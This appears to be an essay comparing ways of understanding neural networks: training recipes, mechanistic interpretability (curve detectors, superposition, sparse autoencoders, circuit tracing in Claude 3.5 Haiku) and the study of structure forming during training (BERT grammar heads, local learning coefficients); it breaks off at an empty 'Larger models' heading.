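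However, a match between a network's representations and the brain's may not reveal the brain's objective. *Beyond the reducing valve* cites a large comparison in which networks with very different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual responses almost equally well. The paper also adds training data as a fourth part of the design, beyond the framework's three. By Lillicrap and Kording's own reasoning, most of what a network learns comes from its data.

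Human objectives may not be fixed in advance either. Gershman (2025) points out in *Subjective functions* that people readily invent new ones. For example, a child walking home may decide not to step on any cracks in the pavement. Gershman looks for a higher-order objective from which an agent could derive such goals. If he is right, that objective could still be part of a compact recipe, but the goals that guide much of everyday behaviour would result from the recipe rather than be part of it.

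This argument has a gap, because a compact training recipe that would be easy to understand once found may still be hard to find. Engineers write a network's recipe themselves, but neuroscientists have to infer the brain's from activity, anatomy and behaviour. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues find that, even in their model networks, changes in the similarity of activity patterns are not generally enough to predict how performance will change. Researchers also need information about the learning rule and the output errors, and they do not yet know how to estimate the learning signals reliably from recordings.

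### Exact reproduction without explanation

The training code, the data and the random seed (a number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the examples) completely describe where a network's weights came from. Anyone who runs the same code with the same data and seed gets exactly the same network, provided the computer does the arithmetic in the same way.

A description of how a network was trained does not explain any single decision the network makes. To find out why it classified a photograph with a snout as a dog, someone with only the code, the training photographs and the random seed would have to train the network and then study what it had learned, in this case the snout unit and its weight.

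The training recipe alone also doesn't explain how a particular weight got its value. To find out which photographs raised or lowered it, someone has to follow or reconstruct the training run. A person who knows only the recipe can say that gradient descent moved the weight in whichever direction reduced the loss, but that general answer is the same for every weight.

Lillicrap and Kording might reply that the recipe is still more useful. They claim that the architecture and weights of a working network alone help with little except the exact task it already performs, while knowing the recipe helps people alter the network or build others. But engineers routinely take a network trained on one set of images and train it further on another, which requires the old weights and a learning rule but not the original data. Even when a recipe is the better guide to building networks, someone who wants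 to know why a network mislabelled a photograph needs different information.

Lillicrap and Kording also set a very high standard for describing trained networks. They allow that there may be an "intermediate language" for compactly describing how a network works. As a test, they suggest that programmers should be able to use such a language to write a powerful image classifier without training it.

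An explanation can be useful even if nobody could build a working network from it. For example, the discovery that certain units in a scene classifier respond to snow and mountains helped explain why removing them impaired the recognition of ski resorts. Lillicrap and Kording themselves accept that a model that leaves out detail might help predict eye movements. The philosopher Chirimuuta argues that a model can predict more accurately but provide less understanding. Artificial networks predict the responses of visual and motor neurons far better than earlier hand-coded models did, but scientists learn less about those responses from them. A simpler model may therefore be worth having even if it predicts less accurately and could not perform the task.

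Lillicrap and Kording have no doubt that a network trained on ImageNet is far easier to understand than a human brain, because researchers have all the information about the network and can run any experiment on it. That would be just as true if everyone had forgotten how the network was trained. They argue for studying training recipes because recipes are compact, but their comparison of a trained network with a brain relies instead on researchers' access to the network.

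### Running, stating and predicting a process

People can know a process in different ways, which are easy to confuse when discussing training. They may be able to run it and get the result, as a user does by launching a training program without reading the code. They may also be able to state it by writing down its steps. Neither ability is enough to predict what the process will produce before running it.

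Even a simple rule can produce results that are hard to foresee. One such rule halves a whole number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps, but starting from 27 takes 111 steps and passes through 9,232.

One could calculate the snout unit's final weight before training started, but researchers are less able to make such predictions for large networks. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that the obstacle is complexity, and emphasise that nothing about the learning process is hidden. They also observe that engineers found today's training methods largely through trial and error, and that theory plays little part in everyday practice.

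Simon and colleagues believe that a predictive theory, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. It would mostly predict coarse quantities, such as how well a network performs, rather than describe every weight. They expect it to develop alongside mechanistic interpretability rather than replace it, much as physics and biology complement each other.

Lillicrap and Kording say that people undeniably understand the code that trains a network. They are right that people can run it and state what it does. They also claim that this knowledge supports useful predictions, which is only partly true. The designer of a convolutional layer can predict that it will detect a pattern in any part of a photograph, but could not have predicted from the training recipe that unit 150 would be the one to respond to airplanes. Experiments that vary the recipe, the data and the random seed are needed to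 show how much more of what a network learns follows from its recipe.

Knowledge about brains has developed in a different order from knowledge about artificial neural networks. Parents raise children whose brains learn normally, although nobody can state the rules by which those brains learn. Discovering those rules would be a major advance, but neuroscientists might still be unable to predict what a given cell would come to respond to.

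### How the field arrived at its recipes

Three years after the paper with Lillicrap, Kording co-wrote *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (Kaznatcheev and Kording, 2022), which complicates the idea that researchers understand training recipes. The paper applies to recipes the distinction between proximate explanations, of how a feature works, and ultimate explanations, of why the feature is there. In the paper's example, the proximate explanation of why caffeine keeps people awake is that it occupies the brain's receptors for adenosine. The ultimate explanation is that coffee plants evolved caffeine as a defence against insects, which share some of our brain chemistry, and that people later took to consuming plants that affected them. Without this history, it would seem a remarkable coincidence that a plant makes such a molecule.

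According to Kaznatcheev and Kording, training recipes have a similar history. Each year's papers at the main machine learning conferences differ from one another, borrow from earlier papers, and vary in how much later researchers copy them. For example, the rectified linear unit spread while the older tanh function became less common. The recipes have therefore benefited from both the training data and the field's experience of what worked and what failed.

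The second source matters because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning algorithm outperforms the others across all possible problems. A recipe can do well only if its built-in assumptions suit the problems it is used on, and Kaznatcheev and Kording attribute that fit to the field's history. If they are right, the recipe contains some information about the world before training begins, so compact principles and data about the world are less separate than the 2019 argument implies.

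Their history also shows that the length of a recipe depends partly on the available software. When Kording built networks in 2002, he had to write separate code for the loss and for its gradients, which he derived by hand. If the two did not match, the model was likely to fail. In 2022, Kaznatcheev needed to write code only for the loss, because automatic differentiation calculated the gradients. A modern recipe is short partly because PyTorch already contains so much of the necessary code. Descriptions of trained networks might also become shorter if researchers found the right vocabulary for them.

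Kaznatcheev and Kording argue that tools such as automatic differentiation make new ideas more likely to work, because one part of a model can adjust when a researcher changes another. They do not claim that researchers invent recipes at random. They acknowledge that their account is qualitative, and they have not established what passes from one generation of papers to the next. Others could use conference archives to measure how features of recipes spread, and perhaps to study rejected papers, which would be a better record of failed designs than evolutionary biologists usually have.

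## The view that a trained network can be read directly

Descriptions of trained networks might be long only because nobody has found the right parts to describe. In 2020, a year after Lillicrap and Kording's paper, Olah and colleagues proposed features and circuits as those parts and made three claims about them:

1. Features are the basic units of a network, and people can understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, and people can read from the weights what a circuit computes.
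3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks, even when the networks learn different tasks.

They called the claims speculative and modeled them on three claims Theodor Schwann made about living cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims have held up, but the third turned out to be badly wrong.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled program, the machine instructions that a computer produces from a programmer's code. Engineers can often work out what such a program does without seeing the code, but they know that a readable version exists because a person wrote one. Nobody wrote a network's weights, and Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a readable version of them exists.

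### Evidence from curve detectors

The best-supported example is a family of units in an early layer of InceptionV1, the image classifier with the car circuit. The units all respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, but each responds most strongly to a different orientation. Nothing in the training procedure specified curves. *Curve Detectors* says that the network learned to sort photographs into categories and the detectors "fell out of gradient descent".

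Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these units detect curves, four of which concern what activates them. Images that a computer optimises to activate a unit contain curves, and so do the photographs that activate it most. Artificial drawings of curves activate it only near the right orientation. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one unit's activity fell as that of the next unit in the family rose.

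The other three arguments concern the weights. A curve detector receives input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. Its weights are positive for detectors with a similar orientation, at positions that trace the curve, and negative for detectors with the opposite orientation. In the next layer, the units that rely on curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and other curved shapes. Finally, the researchers set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their account of how it works, and the hand-set detector behaved much like the original.

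The handmade detector passes a small version of Lillicrap and Kording's test, which is to write a classifier without training it. By 2021, other members of the group had rebuilt a larger piece of a network by hand and spliced it into a trained model, though this was still far from a whole classifier. Olah and colleagues admit that the learned curve detectors have many smaller weights whose role they do not understand, and that some rare stimulus might activate the units for another reason.

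Repetition in the weights shortens the description of a network. Detectors for different orientations have rotated versions of the same weights, so an account of one covers the whole family. Olah estimates in a rough note, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), that this pattern can simplify circuits in early vision by as much as 50 times. If he is right, a circuit of 50,000 weights would come down to about 1,000, which is still a lot to read but may be manageable. The saving comes from the geometry of images, however, so there is no reason to expect the same repetition in weights that encode facts about objects such as balloons.

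The evidence for the third claim was weakest, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors in four well-known image networks with different architectures, and in networks trained on scenes instead of objects. They had also seen units that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, a pattern that often occurs at the edge of an object against a blurred background. Both are simple features from early layers. The claim is harder to demonstrate for later layers, because a unit for fur and a unit for dogs' bodies will respond to many of the same photographs even though they detect different features.

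### Six advantages over neuroscience

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah lists six reasons why his work is easier than a neuroscientist's. They fall into two groups, depending on whether the advantage comes from access to the finished network or from how its designers constructed it:

| Advantage | Artificial network | Brain | Comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | Researchers can record every unit, without noise, for millions of inputs | They can record some cells for a limited number of stimuli | Access |
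| All weights | They have every connection and its strength | A wiring map lacks the strengths | Access |
| Weight-tying | Many units share the same weights | Each cell may be unique | Construction |
| Optimised inputs | They can compute an image that strongly activates a unit | They can do so only through an artificial model of the cell | Access |
| Interventions | They can silence or activate any unit and edit single weights | They can silence or activate cells with light, but cannot edit connections as finely | Access |
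| A shared specimen | Different laboratories can study the same network indefinitely | Every brain differs, and researchers soon lose track of a cell | Access |

Weight-tying is the one advantage that designers build in. In a convolutional network, copies of a unit at different positions in the image share the same weights, so a researcher who understands one copy understands them all. Olah estimates that the human primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, has about 150 million neurons. On a generous definition, early vision in InceptionV1 has about 1,000 distinct units, few enough to study one by one. He says weight-tying often reduces the number of distinct units in early vision by a factor of 10,000 or more. If so, the 1,000 units have at least 10 million copies, and weight-tying accounts for most of the difference from V1.

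Weight-tying would help researchers even if they knew nothing about how the network came to be, because they would find the same weights at every position. The advantage of having all the weights also depends on a fact about how the network is built, the formula that turns a unit's inputs into activity, but anyone who can run the network has that formula. None of the six advantages requires knowing the objective, the learning rule or the data.

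The training data do help researchers make sense of what they find. Olah and colleagues found many units for dogs' heads in InceptionV1. They could see from the weights that separate pathways for heads facing left and right inhibit each other before a later unit combines them. They were not surprised to find so many dog units, since the network had to tell apart more than a hundred breeds.

Optimised inputs come closest to showing whether a unit responds to snouts or to fur. The computer starts with random noise, calculates how each pixel affects the unit's activity, and adjusts the pixels to raise that activity. It repeats this many times without changing the network's weights. Olah argues that whatever appears in the final image is there because it made the unit more active. If the image shows a dog's whole head, the unit responds to more than fur.

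But the method can mislead, because the image also depends on constraints that researchers add to keep it from turning into noise. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) shows that someone can embed a "fooling circuit" in a network, after which the optimised images show whatever that person chooses. This manipulation is deliberate, so it does not show that ordinary training produces such circuits. It does mean that researchers should check an optimised image against real photographs and against the weights, as Olah and colleagues did for curves.

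Neuroscientists have adapted the technique by optimising images for an artificial network that predicts a real cell's responses. Olah doubts that this establishes cause as firmly as the original technique does, because part of the image may activate the artificial unit without affecting the real cell.

### Superposition

Many units respond to several unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked that it was not responding to a subtle property that cats and cars share. Such units make circuits hard to read, since a connection between two units that each respond to five things could serve any of 25 purposes.

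One possible explanation is superposition, in which a network can store many more features than it has units by representing them as directions that overlap slightly. A layer with n units has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

An invented example with two units and three features shows how this works. Let the features be the directions

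A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

where the two numbers are the activities of the two units (which can be negative here, for simplicity). If only feature A is present, the activity is (1, 0). A later unit can read feature A by using A's direction as its incoming weights, which gives 1. Units that read B and C in the same way get −0.5, which a rectified linear unit turns into zero. The later units therefore recover all three values correctly.

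If A and B are both present, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, they cancel out and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works well only when few features occur together. Olah and colleagues make the same point about InceptionV1's dog units, which also respond to cars, since few photographs contain both a dog and a car.

### Sparse autoencoders

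Someone who sees only the activity (1, 0) does not know about A, B and C. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activity of another network to find such directions. It works in three steps:

1. It takes the activity x of a layer and computes the activity aᵢ of each feature in a set much larger than the number of units.
2. It multiplies each feature's activity by that feature's direction dᵢ and adds up the results to get a reconstruction x̂.
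3. Gradient descent adjusts the directions and the weights that compute the aᵢ, so that the reconstruction is accurate and few features are active at a time.

A simple form of the objective is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ aᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Multiplying each activity by the length of its direction, ‖dᵢ‖, stops the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions to compensate. Some versions drop the penalty and instead keep the K largest activities, setting the rest to zero.

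In the example, the activity (1, 0) can be reconstructed perfectly as either A or 2A + B + C, so the reconstruction term alone does not distinguish between them. The penalty is 1 for A and 4 for 2A + B + C, so training favours A. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the inputs on which it is most active.

The same penalty can also produce the wrong features. Suppose A and B nearly always occur together. Their sum, (0.5, 0.87), has length 1, so an autoencoder with a single feature in that direction can represent the pair with a penalty of 1, while separate features for A and B would give a penalty of 2. Training then favours the merged feature, even if later layers of the network use A and B for different purposes.

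*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of ambiguity as a general problem. It cites Leask and colleagues (2025), who found that a network's activity can be divided into learned features in more than one way, so a set of labelled features does not by itself establish what the network's parts are. It also cites Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who compared independently trained autoencoders and found that individual features could differ between them, while the subspaces those features occupied were reproducible. For example, one autoencoder might find directions at 0° and 60° in a plane and another might find 30° and 90°, but both pairs define the same plane. The subspaces are therefore better candidates than the individual features for something that belongs to the network and not to the autoencoder.

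In most networks, nobody knows which directions an autoencoder should find, so it is hard to measure how wrong it is. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, avoided this problem by building a small language model whose parts they knew in advance and training it on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active contribute to the output at any moment. Each neuron adds its own direction to the output, and an autoencoder should find these directions.

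The researchers gave a sparse autoencoder the correct numbers of features and active features, then matched each neuron's direction with the closest one the autoencoder had found. The average match was 0.465, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. The closest of 8,192 random directions would score roughly 0.24 in a space of this size, so the autoencoder did better than chance, but its directions were still far from the neurons' directions even under favourable conditions.

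The score was 0.709 for a transcoder, a similar tool that learns to predict a layer's output from its input, whereas an autoencoder only reconstructs the output. The transcoder therefore has to imitate the layer's computation, which may be why its features were closer to the real ones. It still scored higher than the autoencoder when the researchers varied the number of active features and the design of the tools.

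### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, used transcoders for its most detailed published attempt to trace circuits in a commercial model. Such models have two main types of layer. Attention layers move information between words, and the other layers process the information at each word with units much like those of an image network. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the second type with transcoder features, each of which can contribute to all later layers.

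The replacement is imperfect. On a small test model, it predicted the same next word (or piece of a word) as the original on 50% of prompts. To exclude easy prompts, the researchers used only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. For any single prompt, they can add correction terms that make the two outputs match exactly. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the replacement and the original work in the same way. To test that, the researchers have to intervene in the original model.

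In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. Their replacement had 30 million features. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out the state first and then the capital.

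The researchers traced which active features contributed to the answer and grouped those with similar meanings. They found that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to activate features that raise the probability of the word "Austin". A direct connection from Dallas to Austin operates alongside this two-step route.

They settled their labels and groups first, then tested this account on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features reduced the activity of the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

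For the most informative test, the researchers first found features for California by running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Random damage would be very unlikely to produce the one city that the proposed circuit predicts, so this swap, like switching on the door units, is much stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy.

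The interventions push the model outside its normal range, because they suppress a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual activity. In another experiment, the researchers needed six times the normal activity to turn a request for an antonym into one for a synonym. The swap therefore shows that the two-step route can determine the answer, but not how much that route contributes compared with the shortcut when nobody intervenes.

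The circuit explains why this prompt leads to "Austin", but not from which texts the model learned that Austin is the capital of Texas, or why it learned both a two-step route and a shortcut.

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method to study how the model writes rhyming couplets. They found that features for possible rhyming words are often active before the second line begins, and that these features influence the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers activated features for a different final word in 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. Training to predict one word at a time might suggest that the model improvises and looks for a rhyme only at the end, but someone who knew only the training objective could also have argued that it plans ahead.

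Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, they believe they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method took the attention patterns as given, so it could not explain why the model moved information from one word to another. For some prompts, that was the main thing to explain. The group has since extended the method to cover it.

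### Doubts about the method and the aim

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after finding that ordinary linear decoders were better at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. That is a reason to prefer a decoder when researchers already know what they want to detect. Lindsey and colleagues agree that simpler tools may be enough to test a hypothesis, but expect that the hardest part will often be thinking of the right one. For example, researchers would have to suspect that the model planned its rhymes before they would train a decoder to detect the plans. Neuroscientists face the same problem with brain recordings, and some have begun to try sparse autoencoders on them.

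Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, went further the same year and argued that the aim itself is mistaken. He sees networks as complex systems whose behaviour emerges from a vast number of interactions, so he thinks researchers are unlikely to explain them by working upwards from small parts. He recommends starting from behaviour and broad patterns of activity across a network. His argument resembles Lillicrap and Kording's, but unlike them he still wants to study the trained network.

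Some of the best evidence for his diagnosis comes from the researchers he criticises. Ameisen and colleagues simplify their diagrams by removing the least influential parts, which typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour the diagrams explain. Even then, the diagram for a single word of output often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The simple path from Dallas to Austin is a summary that people made by hand from such a diagram. Lindsey and colleagues say that the most consistent finding of their work was "massive complexity", even in simple cases.

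Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says working out how models operate is of "overriding importance". If he is right, it is worth attempting even with a modest chance of success, but its importance is not evidence for or against Hendrycks's view of how difficult it is.

A better reply is that a summary can be true and useful without being complete. The Dallas circuit predicted the result of a swap that nobody had tried, even though it left out most of the diagram. Hu and colleagues add that researchers should treat the choice of parts as a hypothesis. They cite studies in which a circuit's overall algorithm stayed fairly stable across training and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. A description of the algorithm's steps may therefore stay accurate when a list of its components does not, which gives Hendrycks part of what he wants without abandoning circuits.

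The reply has limits, because some purposes require a higher success rate than others. A method that works on a quarter of prompts can show that a model sometimes plans its rhymes, but it can't rule out a dangerous computation, which Lindsey and colleagues say their method would very probably miss.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to train networks that are easier to read in the first place. They had GPT-4o-mini, another language model, describe each of 100 neurons from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to guess which new texts would activate it. The guesses were 86.6% accurate for a sparse model, with 8 active neurons per layer, and 60.5% accurate for an ordinary model that predicted text about as well. Chance accuracy was 50%. When they trained ordinary layers to imitate the sparse ones, each neuron in the ordinary layers mixed together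 about 150 neurons from the sparse layers.

The circuits were also small. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to give the model's answer at least 95% of its usual probability, and the median was 12 neurons. The model has only five layers and was trained only on children's stories, so the results may not hold for larger models. But its neurons are readable because its designers limited how many could be active at once. Like weight-tying, this limit was built into the network, and it helps by making the trained network easier to inspect.

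## The view that internal structure must be followed through training

Lillicrap and Kording want researchers to study what exists before a network has learned anything, and people who trace circuits study what exists after it has finished learning. Naomi Saphra argues that researchers should also study what happens during training. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she says that most researchers in her field ask how a model works, whereas she asks why it works that way. She thinks people need to know why to predict how a model will behave. Her question is similar to Dretske's about why the light came to make the rat press the lever.

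### Plausible stories about finished networks

In her essay for The Gradient, Saphra compares many explanations of finished networks to just-so stories, such as how the leopard got his spots. They fit what people can see, but nobody has tested them. Her later essay, *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, gives the example of the tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird whose eggs carry swirls and speckles unique to each mother. European scientists assumed the markings were camouflage. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton suggested instead that they help a prinia tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in prinias' nests. Looking harder at an egg would not have shown which explanation was right. The evidence for Swynnerton's idea came from comparing species and watching them change. The finch's favourite hosts have more individually distinctive egg markings than other nesting birds,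 and host species that spread to islands without such parasites gradually lose theirs.

In language models, researchers have found that words with a close grammatical link have similar internal representations, and have concluded that the model groups words by grammar. But linked words also tend to occur together, as "football" and "match" do, so the model may only have learned which words often appear near each other. Saphra thinks the way models develop during training supports the grammatical explanation in this case. Some models encode mostly local information at first, and later learn links between distant words more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases.

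Leftovers from an earlier role can be harder to recognise than the dead snout unit. Saphra describes a case in which other parts of the network have adapted to the leftover, some producing noise and others cancelling it. The leftover no longer does anything useful, but removing it would upset this balance and damage performance. An experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the network relies on it.

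Some tidy patterns in a network are side effects of training that never had a role, and they mislead researchers who assume that the network needs any such pattern. Researchers make the opposite mistake when they dismiss a structure that the network needed earlier in training but no longer needs. Removing that structure from the finished network might do no harm, even though the network could not have learned what it did without it.

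Selective neurons in image classifiers, which respond strongly to one class of image, such as cats, may be an example. Saphra points out that preventing them from forming during training improves performance, even though they seem to be what a classifier needs. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) reviews this work and describes a follow-up which found that networks need selective neurons only briefly, early in training. This is compatible with the damage that Bau and colleagues caused by removing units for snow and mountains, because a network that has developed such units may depend on them even though a network that never had them manages in some other way.

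### Attention heads that follow grammar

Chen, Saphra and colleagues tested one such story thoroughly. They studied BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. Its attention layers contain heads, each of which sets how much information a word receives from each of the others. Some heads specialise in one grammatical relation. When the hidden word is "builds" in a sentence about a bird and its nests, one head gives most weight to the subject, "bird", and another to the object, "nests".

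Before this study, the evidence that BERT relies on these heads came from finished models. In 2019, Clark and colleagues recovered much of a sentence's grammar from the attention weights, but decoding of this kind leaves open whether the heads are a by-product. Voita and colleagues found in the same year that removing the specialised heads did more damage than removing others. Even given the result of this intervention, the heads could still be leftovers of the harder kind.

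Chen and colleagues scored the structure and the ability separately. For the structure, they picked the best attention head for each grammatical relation and counted as its prediction the word that shared the largest attention weight with the word in question. The score is the proportion of correct predictions on newspaper text. For the ability, they used BLiMP, which contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is right when it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so random guessing would score 50%.

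They first compared 25 copies of BERT that other researchers had trained from different random seeds. The structure score did not correlate with either BLiMP performance or the loss, though one might expect copies with a higher score to do better on BLiMP if the heads produce grammatical ability. (The reported R² values, −317 and −2,821, lie far outside the 0 to 1 range of an ordinary fitted line, so they don't show how weak the relationship is.) Saphra suggests that the copies may not have differed enough, since all of them had developed the heads. Similarly, height may predict little about who scores most among professional basketball players, because they are all tall.

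Chen and colleagues then trained BERT themselves from three random seeds and measured both scores along the way. They located sudden changes by finding the step t at which a score's rate of improvement increased most:

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Here f is the score and Δ is a fixed number of steps. In all three runs, the structure score rose sharply at about 20,000 steps, just as the loss began to fall steeply. It then levelled off while the loss kept falling, and soon afterwards the grammar score jumped. The jumps remained when the team used continuous measures instead of right-or-wrong scoring, so the scoring method did not cause them.

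The heads appear before the grammatical ability, which counts against the idea that they are a by-product of it. But some third change could have caused both jumps, one sooner than the other. The argument also depends on the jumps being sharp enough to show which came first, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the jumps might disappear with a different architecture or optimizer settings.

The strongest evidence comes from changing the objective. Chen and colleagues added up the largest attention weights between grammatically linked words and included the total in the loss:

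new loss = usual loss + λ × (attention between linked words)

A positive λ penalises the structure and a negative λ rewards it. They compared the runs after 100,000 steps, averaging over three seeds:

| Training run | Word-prediction loss (lower is better) | BLiMP grammar test | Other language tasks, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 59% |
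| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 69% |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% | 74% |

Promoting the structure made both jumps happen earlier, and suppressing it prevented both. This is good evidence that the grammar score depends on the heads or on something closely tied to them. The dependence is only partial, because the suppressed model still scored 67%, well above chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it eventually learned other ways to represent some of the grammar. Promoting the structure didn't change the final grammar score, and the promoted model did worst on everything else.

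Suppressing the heads may also have changed something else. Chen and colleagues accept this, but note that the jump in grammar followed the jump in structure even when they changed when the structure appeared. Adding any term to the loss also trains the network on two goals at once, which could lower its scores whatever the term measured. A run that penalised attention between unrelated words would show how much of the damage comes from adding a second goal.

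Suppression throughout training also does not show what the heads do in the finished model. If BERT needed them only while it was learning grammar, preventing them from forming would have the same effect. Suppressing them only after the grammar score had jumped would be a better test. Voita's pruning experiment suggests that they still matter, but it has the weakness already described. Because the two experiments have different weaknesses, they support each other.

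The last row of the table shows an effect that nobody could have found by studying only a finished model. With the structure suppressed, the loss began to fall quickly at about 6,000 steps, well before the usual drop. Chen and colleagues think the model was learning to use the general content of more distant words, and that in ordinary training this strategy competes with grammar. Briefly delaying the heads gave the other strategy time to develop, and the final loss was slightly lower than usual, though the advantage faded with longer training. If the suppression lasted too long, the sudden rise in the structure score never occurred. Models performed worst when the penalty ended while the other strategy was still developing.

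### Counting the constraints on the weights

Chen and colleagues knew which heads to watch because others had already described them. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) look for important moments in training without knowing in advance what will form. Their approach, developmental interpretability, draws on the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory. They track one number, the local learning coefficient, across checkpoints.

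The coefficient measures how tightly the data constrain the weights. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at the trained weights. As ε shrinks, so does the volume, approximately as

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log(1/ε))^(m − 1)

The exponent λ (unrelated to the λ in BERT's penalty) is the local learning coefficient, c is a constant, and m is a whole number. In simple cases m equals 1 and the logarithm drops out.

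Because the snout unit and the ear unit are active on the same photographs, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, and near the best value the extra loss is roughly proportional to (v₁ + v₂ − 1.39)². The good settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. If the two units were active on different photographs, each weight would have its own best value, the good settings would fill an ellipse whose area is proportional to ε, and λ would be 1. Reducing ε to a hundredth of its value shrinks the strip to a tenth of its area and the ellipse to a hundredth. In cases like these, λ is half the number of directions in which the data fix the weights. A direction in which the loss rises more gently, as the fourth power of the distance, adds ¼ to λ instead of ½.

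*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) calculates the coefficient for a small network that compresses six features into two dimensions. Moving from a solution that arranges five features in a pentagon to one that arranges all six in a hexagon fixes three more parameters, two weights and a bias. This raises the coefficient from 7 to 8.5, while the loss falls from 0.069 to 0.048.

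Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large language model, so researchers estimate it. They start from the trained weights w*, let the weights wander at random with a preference for low loss and a pull back towards w*, and record how much the loss rises on average:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*)

Here n is the number of examples and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The estimate is low if the weights can move in many directions without raising the loss much.

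Watanabe's theory also gives a reason to expect stages. In Bayesian learning, which weighs all possible settings by how well they explain the data, the favoured region is the one with the lowest value of roughly

n × loss + λ × log n

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.07 and a coefficient of 7, and another has a loss of 0.05 and a coefficient of 8.5. With 100 examples, the totals are about 39 and 44, so Bayesian learning favors the simpler solution. With 1,000 examples, they are about 118 and 109, so it favors the more accurate one. Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning, however, and Hoogland and colleagues say that the general connection between the two is not yet understood.

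### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. They divided the run wherever the estimated coefficient briefly levelled off, then looked for changes inside the model and in its output:

| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token (a word or piece of a word) usually follows the current one |
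| 900–6,500 | Common longer phrases, and the use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that look at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Heads that complete a repeated pattern |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

The induction circuit forms during the third and fourth stages. If "the cat" appeared earlier in a text and "the" appears again, the circuit raises the probability of "cat". Some of its attention heads had begun to exchange information during the second stage, before the model's output or attention patterns showed any measurable sign of the circuit.

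The coefficient showed when to look, but people still had to work out what had changed. It also fell during the third stage even though the circuit was forming, which the theory does not explain. Despite the word "drives" in the title, Hoogland and colleagues leave it to future work to establish that changes in the coefficient cause changes in structure.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) later studied the same small model in more detail in *Embryology of a Language Model*. To measure each head's involvement in each prediction, they nudged the head's weights and checked whether the changes that hurt the model overall also hurt that prediction. They then plotted predictions with similar patterns of head involvement close together, and could watch the induction circuit emerge during training. They also saw a previously unnoticed cluster associated with counting spaces and line breaks. The plots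 developed in much the same way in four runs with different seeds.

These are only observations, but *Patterning* (2026) describes interventions. Its researchers changed how heavily different data were weighted at the start of training, which stunted the cluster for spaces and grew a similar one for brackets and other delimiters. In a separate parenthesis-balancing task, they used the local learning coefficients of two algorithms to steer training towards either one. Results like these are better evidence than changes that coincide on a training curve, because the researchers chose the outcome beforehand.

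### Larger models

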